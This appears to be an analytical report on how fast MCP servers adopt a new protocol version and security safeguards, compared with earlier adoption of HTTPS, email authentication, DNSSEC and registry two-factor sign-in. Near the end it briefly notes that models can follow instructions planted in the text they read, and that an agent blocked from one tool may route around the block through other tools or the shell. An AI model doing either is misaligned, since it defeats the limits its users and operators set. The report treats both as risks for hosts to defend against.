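Under earlier versions, a client opened each connection with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message stating its version and features, and the server replied with its own. In Willison's example, calling one tool took two requests, the first to start a session and the second to make the call. Under the July 2026 version, the client can send the call immediately, because every request states the client's version and features. The client can also check what the server supports first by sending a new message, `server/discover`. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and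 Compatibility* (2026) requires every server to answer it.

Anyone can therefore check which protocol a remote server supports by sending it both messages. The new message is harmless because, under Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), it contains only the client's own details. The test fails only if the server is down, replies with something unexpected or requires a sign-in first.

A server can support both the old and new protocols, and so can a client. These combinations work:

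| | Old-only server | Server with both | New-only server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-only client | Works | Works | Fails |
| Client with both | Works | Works | Works |
| New-only client | Fails | Works | Works |

A host that dropped the old handshake would lose access to every server that supports only that handshake, so hosts have a good reason to keep it. As long as they do, those servers continue to work and their developers have little reason to update them.

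### Kits, announcements and running servers

The official software development kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# all supported the new version on the day of its release, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. Many companies announced support within days. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* concluded that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately".

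Some of these companies had changed their servers. GitHub updated its server before the official release, which let it remove a session database and stop reading the body of every request. But the announcements can't show what share of servers changed, because companies that did nothing had nothing to announce. Even Anthropic, where MCP began, wrote on release day that support was still to come in its own products (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

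A new version of a software development kit (SDK) changes a server only after the server's developer installs it, adapts the code and deploys the result. The Model Context Protocol page for the Python SDK advises developers to keep their projects below version 2 until they have migrated. Real Python (2026) reports that a migrated server then answers both old and new clients without further configuration.

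Default settings also affect how a new kit opens a connection. The TypeScript edition of Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* describes a client that still opens with the old handshake unless its developer changes a setting. A host built on the newest TypeScript kit can therefore look out of date to every server it contacts. This default is cautious, because some local servers shut down when their first message is anything other than `initialize`. The Python edition of *Protocol versions* describes a client that, by default, tries the new message first and falls back to the old handshake.

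### One thousand servers, probed twice

The best evidence on running servers comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They copied the official registry on 24 October 2026 and found 31,326 entries with a suitable remote address. They set aside 50 for a trial run and drew 1,000 at random from the rest. That day they sent each of the 1,000 addresses one `server/discover` message and one `initialize` message, and they repeated the test on 24 November. They did not sign in or call any tools, and they kept every entry in the results even if it stopped responding.

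| Response | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Sign-in required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

The first three rows cover the entries whose protocol the researchers could observe, 626 in October and 549 in November. The old-only share of these entries fell from 79.7% to 72.9%, so almost four months after the release, most observable servers had not adopted the new version. The 95% confidence interval for November is 59.2% to 82.4%, which accounts for the fact that servers under one domain tend to behave alike.

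Many servers were further behind than that. In November, 523 entries completed the old handshake. The researchers had requested the November 2025 version, but 185 of these entries selected an older one, including 17 that selected the original version from November 2024.

Of the 422 entries that supported only the old protocol in October and were observable on both dates, 27 (6.4%) had added the new protocol by November, and none had dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain, so they probably reflect one operator's decision. The other 11 were under 11 different domains.

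Even 27 upgrades may be an overcount. In October, 17 of these entries, including all 16 under the one domain, answered the old handshake without a sign-in but required one for the new message, so they may already have supported the new protocol. Excluding every entry that blocked the new message in October leaves 10 upgrades among 386 entries (2.6%). The count could also be too low, because three old-only entries moved to addresses that the researchers did not probe. If all three had upgraded, the original rate would rise from 6.4% to 7.1%.

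Neglect does not explain all of the delay. Servers can report a version number for their own software, and by November this number had changed for 22 of the 27 entries that adopted the new protocol and for 77 of the 395 that did not. The developers or operators of those 77 entries had apparently updated their software within the month, so they were maintaining their servers but had other priorities. There were fewer operators than entries, because one operator probably ran 16 of the entries.

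### Why the falling share overstates migration

The 79.7% and 72.9% figures describe different groups of servers, so the drop between them doesn't directly measure how many servers switched over. Between October and November, 86 entries became unobservable, and 77 of those had been old-only. Encryption failures at a single host hid 46 of them. Nine other entries became observable, five of them old-only.

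If none of the 27 entries had upgraded, the November count would have been 427 old-only entries out of 549, or 77.8%. The share would still have fallen by about two percentage points, even though no server had changed. If the failing host had been working in November and its 46 entries were still old-only, the old-only share would have been 75.0% instead of 72.9%.

Dividing by all 1,000 entries keeps the denominator fixed. The number of entries that answered the new message rose from 127 to 149, an increase of 2.2 percentage points. After allowing for shared domains, the 95% interval is −0.1 to +6.1 points, which narrowly includes zero, so there may have been no change.

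### Why the August result doesn't extend the curve

An earlier study seems to offer a third data point. For the preprint *How a young AI-protocol ecosystem absorbs a breaking change*, Sunkavalli (2026) sent the same two messages to a random sample of 400 servers from the registry about four weeks after the release. Of the 188 that could be tested, 3 (1.6%) supported the new protocol. Wang and colleagues' equivalent figures are 20.3% in October and 27.1% in November. Plotted together, the three figures would show a steep rise followed by a slowdown.

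The two studies measured adoption too differently for their results to be compared directly. Sunkavalli counted publishers, while Wang and colleagues counted registry entries, which gave a publisher with 50 entries 50 times the weight of a publisher with one. Sunkavalli also sent an extra test message to catch servers that respond positively to anything. Wang and colleagues did not, so they may have counted a few such servers as supporting the new protocol.

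The larger problem is that most of the servers in the second study were new. Wang and colleagues could retrieve the history of 991 of their entries, and 581 of those were first published after Sunkavalli's test. The whole registry was growing at a similar pace. It held 21,643 servers in Kraishan's August count and 49,562 records in late October.

New servers can raise the share of servers that support a new protocol, even if no old server changes. Suppose a registry has 188 servers in August, and 3 of them support the protocol. By October, developers have added 270 servers, and a third of these (90) support it because they were built with an up-to-date kit. The share is then 93 out of 458, or 20.3%, which matches the real October figure without any upgrades to old servers. The actual proportion of new servers with support may have been higher or lower than a third.

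Growth has distorted MCP statistics before. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted 33,319 MCP-related GitHub repositories in June 2026, 49.5% of which came from a second wave of growth. Percentages measured before and after that wave would mostly describe different projects.

Wang and colleagues plan to test their 1,000 entries again around 24 December. This will provide a third data point comparable with the first two, because the servers and messages will be the same.

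### How long until half have moved?

The monthly rate gives a rough idea of how long the remaining servers might take. If a fraction *r* of the old-only servers add the new protocol each month, the fraction still old-only after *n* months is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Half have moved when this reaches 0.5, so

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 27/422, or 6.4%, half would move in about 10 months. Excluding the largest domain lowers *r* to 11/406, or 2.7%, and half would then move in about 25 months.

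| Basis for the monthly rate | Rate | Half have moved | Nine in ten have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observed upgrades | 6.4% | 10 months | 35 months |
| Without the largest domain | 2.7% | 25 months | 84 months |
| Without entries that blocked the new message in October | 2.6% | 26 months | 88 months |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.6% | 43 months | 143 months |
| High end of the 95% interval | 16.4% | 4 months | 13 months |

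If the count starts in October 2026, the halfway point falls in late summer 2027 in the first row and in November 2028 in the second. The interval in the last two rows, which allows for shared domains, is so wide that the data fit both a quick transition and one that lasts years. The last column matters most for security because an attacker can choose the servers that are furthest behind.

All of these figures assume a constant rate, which one month of data can't confirm. The rate could rise suddenly if a large hosting company upgraded all its customers at once. It could also fall, because the keenest developers tend to upgrade first and abandoned servers are never upgraded. If a fifth of old-only servers had no maintainer, adoption would never reach the nine-in-ten mark unless those servers shut down. Developers also have no deadline to upgrade. The project's deprecation policy governs when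 it can remove features from new versions, but Wang and colleagues note that the specification sets no date for retiring old versions.

### Is a protocol upgrade a good guide to security?

The move to the new protocol is only a proxy for the adoption of security practices, and it could mislead in either direction.

Security practices may spread more slowly than the new protocol. The protocol makes remote servers cheaper to run, and development kits automate much of the work of adopting it. Labeling tools accurately or asking users before deleting files brings no such saving, and requires decisions that developers must make themselves.

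Some fixes could spread faster, though, because developers can adopt them without rewriting any code. The maintainers of the Python kit still publish security fixes for its older line, so a server can have every available patch and still support only the old protocol version. A server's protocol version is therefore weak evidence of whether it is patched.

The sample also leaves out the 275 entries that required a sign-in in November, which Wang and colleagues could not observe. These servers matter more because they are more likely to protect private data. Their operators may upgrade sooner because they have more to lose, or later because a company has to test each change.

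Upgrading makes some safeguards easier to add. Supabase, a database hosting company, runs its MCP server without sessions, which made it hard under the old protocol for the server to ask the user a question during a call. In the release announcement, Supabase's head of product welcomed the chance to confirm with users before a query deletes data.

A developer still has to build that confirmation. A cautious server could offer `cancel_event` only to hosts that can relay its questions to the user. Wang and colleagues looked for similar behavior by asking servers with the new protocol for their tools twice, once as a client that could relay questions and once as a client that could not. Each of the 108 servers that answered both requests in November listed the same tool names both times. Some may still refuse the call itself when they can't ask the user, but the researchers did not test this.

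### Practices that researchers have measured only once

The main evidence on clients is older. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 clients listed in online marketplaces. In August 2025, 95 of them (27.9%) supported Streamable HTTP, the newer way of connecting to remote servers, which MCP had introduced that March. The paper concluded that clients were lagging behind the specification.

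That may be true, but one count can't show how quickly clients were adopting Streamable HTTP. The 95 may have included many new clients that supported it from their first release. Nearly all of the 341 could connect to local servers, and clients that connect only to local servers don't need it.

The same problem affects the practices that matter most for security. No published study appears to have measured any of these twice on the same set of servers or hosts:

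- **Sign-in.** Zhou and colleagues surveyed live servers once, and the other scans counted different things.
- **Tool labels.** Afsar's random draw from the registry gives the share of unlabelled tools at one time. Someone could repeat the draw to find out whether labelling is improving.
- **Approval by default.** Yao and colleagues examined one set of hosts once.
- **Version pinning.** Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, collected 9,200 entries from projects' configuration files, which state the servers each project uses and how to start them. They list the frequency of pinning as a question for future research, so even a first figure is missing.
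- **Patching.** Guo and colleagues found that developers had updated 40.9% of servers within the previous 90 days. An update need not fix a security flaw, and the figure has no later counterpart.

None of these is enough to infer how quickly software adopts new rules. Guo and colleagues' data need extra care because the paper reports that 21.9% of servers had been inactive for more than a year, when MCP itself was less than a year old. Either those projects predated the protocol or the data contain errors.

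The registry history that Bharti and Kraishan used to measure drift can't supply the missing data, because it doesn't record whether a server checks its callers' tokens or whether a host gets the user's approval before deleting a file.

### A few platforms can move many servers

The 16 upgrades under one domain suggest that adoption depends heavily on a few operators. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measured how concentrated hosting is by trying 179 remote addresses. Of these, 150 came from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers, and 29 came from the official registry. Of the 76 addresses that were reachable, 65 (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network.

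Sohail summarised this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The result was 0.736. Values above 0.25 count as highly concentrated, and 1 means one company has the whole market.

The sample exaggerates the concentration. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 reachable servers, all under its own domain. If those 56 were all on Cloudflare's network, as the shared domain suggests, then only 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry were on it. The index for those 20 would be about 0.28, which is barely above the threshold and based on very few servers. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, which must be a mistake, because the official registry did not open until that September.

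Of the 56 servers hosted by Smithery, 53 required sign-in and the other 3 failed to connect. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required sign-in and 7 let anyone list their tools. Smithery handles sign-in at its own gateway, so its customers get it without building it themselves. Careful developers may also be more likely to choose such a host, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

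If the platform's default is the main cause, a hosting company could bring a practice to all its customers in one release, much faster than thousands of developers could separately. That works for practices a gateway can apply, such as sign-in and logging. A gateway can't accurately label a tool whose code it has never examined, or control what a host shows its user.

Relying on a few companies also lets one failure affect many servers. For example, encryption failures at a single host hid 46 of Wang and colleagues' old-only entries. When a platform puts its servers behind a sign-in, researchers cannot examine them from outside. Sohail could scan the tool definitions of only 7 of the 76 reachable servers. To make the rest checkable, Sohail suggests a public log where each server would record a signed copy of its definitions whenever they change.

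## How long did security take on earlier platforms?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is two years old, and researchers have tracked only one of its changes month by month. Older platforms have longer records. The web, email, Android phones and the package registries npm and PyPI all attracted many users before they added or strengthened important safeguards.

### Web encryption

Browsers fetch pages through the HTTP protocol, which originally sent everything in readable form. Anyone on the same network could read a page or change it on the way. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The browser does this using a certificate, a file in which a company it trusts vouches for the site's key. Netscape added HTTPS to its browser in the mid-1990s, and the internet's main standards body published a description of it in 2000.

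Few sites used HTTPS at first. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, reported fewer than 300,000 certificates when there were 40 million .com names alone. Even if every certificate had belonged to a different .com name, fewer than one in 130 would have had one. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and somebody had to install it. HTTPS spread among shops and banks because Visa and Mastercard required it of online shops, but most other sites had little reason to pay for it.

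Adoption rose sharply about a decade later. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) found that the HTTPS share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. It has barely risen since. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that most desktop browsing in both Chrome and Firefox used HTTPS by February 2017, 17 years after the standard and more than 20 after Netscape's version. On Android phones, Chrome users still spent more time on unencrypted sites.

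Most page visits used HTTPS before most websites did. In February 2017, half of the top websites still used HTTP by default, and most servers outside the top sites did not support HTTPS at all. In April 2018, Thompson, Savage and colleagues attributed the high share of encrypted visits to a minority of popular sites. MCP tool calls may likewise have moved to the new protocol faster than servers have. Wang and colleagues' survey would not show this, because it counted each registry entry once, however many calls it received.

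Even for page visits, the measured share of HTTPS depends on what the browser counts. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who use an HTTPS search engine and read the same nine HTTP results. One opens each result in a new tab, and 10% of that person's page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to the search page after each result, and the share is 50%.

This may help explain why recent figures disagree. Willison (2025) cites statistics showing that HTTPS rose from 39% of Firefox traffic at the start of 2016 to about 80% in December 2025, which is well below Chrome's figures. The two browsers also have different users, so it is safer to compare each with its own earlier figures.

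Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic is hard to encrypt because it goes to private addresses, such as those of home routers and company intranets. Many networks use the same private address, so a certificate authority has no single owner to issue a certificate to. In Chrome's October 2025 figures, HTTPS accounted for 84% of visits on Linux and 95% on Windows. Excluding private addresses, the shares were nearly 97% and 98%.

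### Email, phones and package registries

Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three safeguards address this. SPF, published in 2006, lets a domain's owner list the computers that may send its mail. DKIM, from 2007, adds a signature to each message. DMARC, from 2012, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks.

Domain owners could ignore SPF, DKIM and DMARC until large mail providers began requiring them. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo started requiring SPF or DKIM from every sender, and all three from bulk senders. Most legitimate messages probably passed at least one check long before then, because a few large companies send much of the world's email. Bulk senders could still meet the DMARC requirement without asking receivers to take action against forged mail.

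Android's change was much faster. Early versions listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, asks for a sensitive permission, such as camera access, when an app first needs it, and lets the user refuse that permission alone. By late 2017, about half of Android devices in use ran that version or a later one. People got the new prompts when they updated or replaced their phones.

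Apps took longer to adopt the permission prompts. A developer who built for an older version of Android could keep the all-or-nothing list of permissions, even on a new phone. Google's app store closed this gap in 2018 by requiring new apps and updates to target a recent version. These dates don't show whether anybody read the prompts.

The main danger in package registries was a stolen password, which lets a thief publish a malicious version of a package under a trusted name. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the developer's phone. npm introduced it in 2017, and PyPI, the main registry for Python, did so in 2019. In 2022, npm required it for the maintainers of its most-used packages. In January 2024, more than 20 years after it opened, PyPI began requiring it for everyone who publishes.

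Signing has moved more slowly than account protection. In 2023, npm added signed records of how a package was built, and PyPI added a similar feature in 2024. Both registries made signing optional. When PyPI's version launched, Python's standard installer did not check the signatures, so developers gained little by signing their packages. Kraishan found that the official MCP registry still lacks most of these protections.

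### The safeguard that stayed rare

When a user opens a website, the computer looks up the site's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. An attacker who forges the reply can send the user to a different machine. DNSSEC prevents this with a chain of signatures. The operator of the directory's top level signs the key for .com, the operator of .com signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs its addresses. A computer that knows only the top-level operator's key can check the rest of the chain.

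The first DNSSEC standard appeared in 1997. Nine years later, Ozment and Schechter explained why the companies that run top-level domains such as .com were reluctant to use it. Signing everything could double or triple the bandwidth they needed, and an expert who helped lead work on DNS standards saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for them.

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky revealed a design flaw that made forging DNS replies much easier. Two years later, the head of an industry group said in *Trust net* that adoption of DNSSEC, which protects against such forgery, was picking up. But *Retrofitting Security into Network Protocols* (2014) described deployment as severely limited more than 15 years after standardisation, and often incorrect where it existed. The announcements welcoming MCP's July 2026 version deserve the same caution as that claim.

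### Years to majority use

| Safeguard | Platform opened | Safeguard published | Majority reached | Years | What changed the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption (HTTPS) | 1991 | 2000 (in browsers since the mid-1990s) | February 2017, for desktop browsing | 17 | Free certificates, search ranking and browser warnings |
| Email sender checks | 1980s | 2006 (SPF) | By February 2024, for mail to Gmail and Yahoo | At most 18 | Large senders, then the providers' requirement |
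| Android prompts at time of use | 2008 | 2015 | Late 2017, for devices | 2 | New phones, then app store rules |
| Two-factor sign-in on npm | 2010 | 2017 | By the end of 2022, for the most-used packages | About 5 | Registry requirement |
| Two-factor sign-in on PyPI | 2003 | 2019 | By January 2024, for active publishers | Under 5 | Registry requirement |
| Signed internet names (DNSSEC) | 1980s | 1997 | Not by 2014 | More than 15 | Little |

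The dates for email and the registries are upper limits, because they mark when a rule took effect, and majority adoption may have come earlier. The rows also count different things, and six hand-picked cases can't prove a general law. Still, the difference between the fast and slow cases is large. Google controlled Android's software and its main app store, and each registry could set conditions for its own publishers. No one had such control over the web, email or DNS, where thousands or millions of separate organisations had to act.

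### Why early adopters wait

Ozment and Schechter explain slow adoption by comparing a safeguard's burden on each user with its benefit to that user. The burden is often the same however many others have adopted the safeguard, but the benefit grows as more people do. If the first adopters would be worse off, nobody starts, even though everyone might gain if they all adopted it together. The tipping point is the share of users at which the benefit of adopting begins to exceed the burden.

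Some safeguards avoid this problem. SSH, an encrypted way to control a distant computer, spread quickly because a company could install it on its own machines and get nearly all the benefit at once. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a review for the board that oversees internet standards, adds that nobody had to set up a central system for keys first. An SSH program accepts a server's key on the first connection and remembers it. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", but users liked it.

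Proof of identity is especially hard to introduce to a network that already works without it. Ozment and Schechter use the example of Bob, who receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery and Bob should reject it, but if she has never signed anything, it may be genuine. Unless Bob knows whether Alice signs her mail, he must either accept forgeries or reject genuine mail from everyone who doesn't sign.

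A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose every mail company would pay $3 per user each year to sign its messages and check the ones it receives. If a fraction *x* of companies sign, checking prevents fraud worth 10*x* dollars per user. If Bob's company can tell which others sign, it rejects only forgeries, so adopting pays when

10*x* > 3, or *x* > 30%.

If it can't tell, it has to reject all unsigned mail to get the same protection. Suppose the lost mail costs 12(1 − *x*) dollars per user, which shrinks as more companies sign. Adopting now pays only when

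10*x* > 3 + 12(1 − *x*), or *x* > 68%.

The tipping points move as follows if somebody changes the costs:

| Situation | Receivers can tell who signs | Receivers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 68% |
| Free software cuts the cost from $3 to $1 | 10% | 59% |
| A $3 fine for companies that don't adopt | Just above 0% | 55% |

In this example, a way to tell who signs helps much more than free software. One company with 40% of the market could push adoption past the first tipping point by adopting alone, but not past the second. The example uses straight lines to keep the arithmetic simple. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve where each new adopter adds less benefit than the last, which would give lower tipping points for the same maximum benefit.

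DMARC gives Bob part of what he lacks by letting a domain's owner announce that receivers should reject mail that fails the checks. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter hoped that signed DNS records would carry such announcements. DMARC also uses DNS, but it does not require the records to be signed with DNSSEC, so its designers did not have to wait for DNSSEC to spread.

Thaler (2017) notes in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* that organisations delay when a change benefits them only after many others have made it. Waiting can therefore be rational even when everybody agrees that the change is good. Supporting the old and new versions side by side is easier, but developers then keep building on the old one, and attackers can force the use of the weaker version by pretending not to understand the stronger one. The overlap can last for years. Wang and colleagues cite a study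 in which 49 of 51 applications still worked with Python 2 about eight years after the release of Python 3.

A protocol can succeed for years without good security. Thaler and Aboba found that security flaws rarely limit a protocol's early growth, because attackers take an interest only once it has enough users. The early web, for example, had no protection for credit card numbers. Later, it matters whether the design leaves room for repairs. They also advise waiting five to ten years before judging that a protocol has failed, which for MCP would mean 2029 at the earliest.

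### Free and automatic tools

In late 2015 the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) opened Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that a server's software can request and install automatically. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blamed the slow spread of encryption on technical complexity and bad economic incentives, both of which Let's Encrypt reduced.

Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025). By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, and by late 2025 often ten million. It served 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier, according to its annual report (ISRG, 2025).

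But Let's Encrypt can't explain the whole rise. When it started, 39% of page loads already used encryption. At almost the same time, Google began favouring HTTPS sites slightly in its search results, the White House ordered federal agencies to adopt HTTPS, and in early 2017 browsers began warning people who typed passwords into unencrypted pages. The number of top websites that used HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017, but several of these changes were under way then, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

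Automation seems to have mattered as much as price. According to Ozment and Schechter, the main burden of DNSSEC for a domain owner was the work of managing keys and signing records. A free program that still needs an expert to run it does not remove that burden.

### Safe defaults

Very few people turn on a safeguard themselves. Firefox has a setting, HTTPS-Only Mode, that asks before opening an unencrypted page. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about two million users ever enabled it, and about a third of them turned it off again. The study used data from more than 140 million Firefox users, so probably fewer than 1.5% ever enabled the mode.

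Developers had drawn the same lesson much earlier. Financial Cryptography's *H3* (2007) blamed the poor uptake of encrypted email on programs that expected users to turn on encryption. It proposed the following rule for good protocols: "There is only one Mode, and it is Secure."

However, a browser can lose users if a strict default stops pages from working. Mozilla therefore built a less strict mode, HTTPS-First, which tries an encrypted connection and silently falls back to an unencrypted one if that fails. This protects people who would never open a settings page, but an attacker can still force an unencrypted connection by blocking the encrypted one.

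Defaults take effect fastest when one operator sets them for many others. Wang and colleagues cite studies of QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, which found that large operators switched it on across their networks almost at once, while people who managed their own servers took years to upgrade. This fits the MCP data, in which a single domain accounted for most of the observed upgrades.

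### Warnings

For years Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure" in the address bar. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why that was a weak defence. Many people don't notice such labels. Some unencrypted connections last only an instant before the site redirects the browser, so the label never appears. Even when it does appear, the browser has already sent the data.

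The plateau after 2020 suggests that the remaining sites were no longer switching to encryption because of labels. In October 2026 Google changed Chrome to ask every user by default before opening an unencrypted public site. Google could do this without annoying people because most sites already used encryption. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome also avoids repeating the warning for sites the user visits regularly.

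The warning put pressure on site owners as well as users. Before the change, Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Switching to encryption wasn't especially hard for many of them, but nobody had paid attention to it.

Agent hosts are in the opposite position because most MCP tools have no label marking them as safe. A host that warned about every unlabelled tool would interrupt its users constantly. Chrome's experience suggests getting developers to label their tools first, then warning about the exceptions.

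### Refusal by a gatekeeper

The clearest dates in the table come from cases where an organization refused access to anyone who didn't comply. PyPI could make two-factor sign-in universal among its publishers because nobody can publish there without its permission. But this kind of rule only affects those who need the access, so the card companies' rule made shops adopt HTTPS but did little for other websites.

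Gatekeepers can also act much faster now than in the early years of HTTPS. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate companies' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of preparing the web for quantum computers. Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates still depend on those keys. Site owners have 102 days to replace their certificates, compared with the year or more that MCP's maintainers normally allow before removing a feature.

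Such a short deadline is realistic partly because of the earlier pushes. Google could contact every affected certificate company directly, and many sites can now replace a certificate automatically. In 2006, many site owners would have had to buy and install a new certificate by hand.

A deadline doesn't guarantee that people prepare for it. Wang and colleagues cite research on programs that depend on AI models hosted by a provider. A program's requests fail once the provider retires its model, yet most of the observed changes came after the retirement date. Refusing requests gets late developers to update, but some of their programs will stop working first.

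Gatekeepers also hold back because they could lose customers. If one mail provider rejects unsigned messages, its users may leave for a provider that delivers them. Thaler suggests that a neutral organisation can persuade competitors to move at the same time, as the Internet Society did for a new version of the internet's addressing system. Gmail and Yahoo also introduced their email rules together. The foundation that houses MCP could persuade the makers of large hosts to do the same.

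### Where agent protocols are similar

A few popular hosts and official software kits are in a similar position to browsers. If their makers turn on a safeguard by default, many users get it without doing anything. The hosts also compete with one another, so each has a reason not to be the first to impose strict rules.

The official MCP registry has the advantage of being new, because a rule for new entries would soon cover most of it. The registry more than doubled in size between August and late October 2026. If none of the older servers had disappeared, a rule applied only to entries added after the August count would have covered 56% of the registry by late October. PyPI's operators, by contrast, had to bring two decades' worth of existing publishers under their rules.

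The theory also helps to predict which MCP practices will need a push:

| Practice | What the first adopter gains | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts in a host | Protection for that host's users, whatever servers do | Android prompts |
| Pinning tool definitions | Warning of later changes, without any help from the server | SSH's memory of a server's key |
| Sign-in on a remote server | Protection for the operator's own data | Two-factor sign-in |
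| Labels on tools | Little until hosts act on them | Package signatures |
| Signed tool definitions | Little until hosts check them and most servers have them | Email signatures |
| Shared trace identifiers | Little unless both client and server record them | Email signatures |

Developers can adopt the first three practices in their own products without waiting for others, though these practices have drawbacks such as extra prompts. For the last three, a host's maker has little reason to support a feature that few servers use, and server developers have little reason to add one that hosts ignore. Writing the feature into the specification does not solve this. A large host or the registry would have to take on some of the burden first.

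Bob's problem also applies to signed definitions. If most honest servers don't sign, a host that rejects unsigned definitions loses most of its tools. The registry could record which publishers always sign, so that a host could reject unsigned definitions from those publishers and still accept them from others.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The earlier safeguards mostly rely on checks that software can make exactly, such as whether a certificate is valid for a site or whether a code from a developer's phone is correct. But HTTPS protects only against attackers on the network, as Felt and colleagues point out, so a malicious page can still arrive over an encrypted connection.

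That limit matters more for agents, because the caller is a language model that may follow instructions planted in the text it reads, even when every server has a verified name, a signed definition and proper sign-in. Nearly all browsing was well protected against eavesdroppers once web encryption reached 95%, but 95% adoption of the MCP practices would still leave open one of the main ways to attack agents.

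Blocking is also less dependable for agents than for browsers. When Chrome blocks a page, it doesn't try another way to load it, but an agent that can't use a blocked tool may try a different one, or run shell commands if the host gives it access. A rule that covers only MCP calls could therefore shift the agent's activity to routes with weaker controls, so the host has to apply its limits to every route the agent can take.

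Software is also quicker to write and change than it was when HTTPS spread. Coding agents can update a server for a new version of MCP much faster than a person could, so safeguards take less work to adopt. But the operator still has to decide to make the change, test it and deploy it. Coding agents can also spread outdated practices by copying patterns from code written before a rule changed.

The rules also change faster. HTTPS could take two decades to become normal partly because encrypting the connection remained the right practice throughout. MCP's maintainers deprecated open client registration only 16 months after first recommending it, so developers who adopted it promptly now have to replace that work.

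## How fast are agents' abilities and uses growing?

Agents become more capable through better models (ability) and more powerful tools (access). The number of tool calls that safeguards have to cover also depends on how much people use agents (volume). All three have grown quickly since 2024, at different rates.

### Ability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents' ability by how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent should complete about half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon usually finishes a 40-hour task several times faster than a person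 would.

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests had few very long tasks and that the human times for some of those were guesses.

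METR has since added longer tasks, and it published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025, by Cotra's figures.

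The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could really be between 17 and 92 hours.

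Doublings also aren't equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tests with checkable answers may overstate models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's new tests also included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's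 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a note in a calendar invitation is a genuine request also takes judgment, so a long time horizon is poor evidence that an agent can resist planted text.

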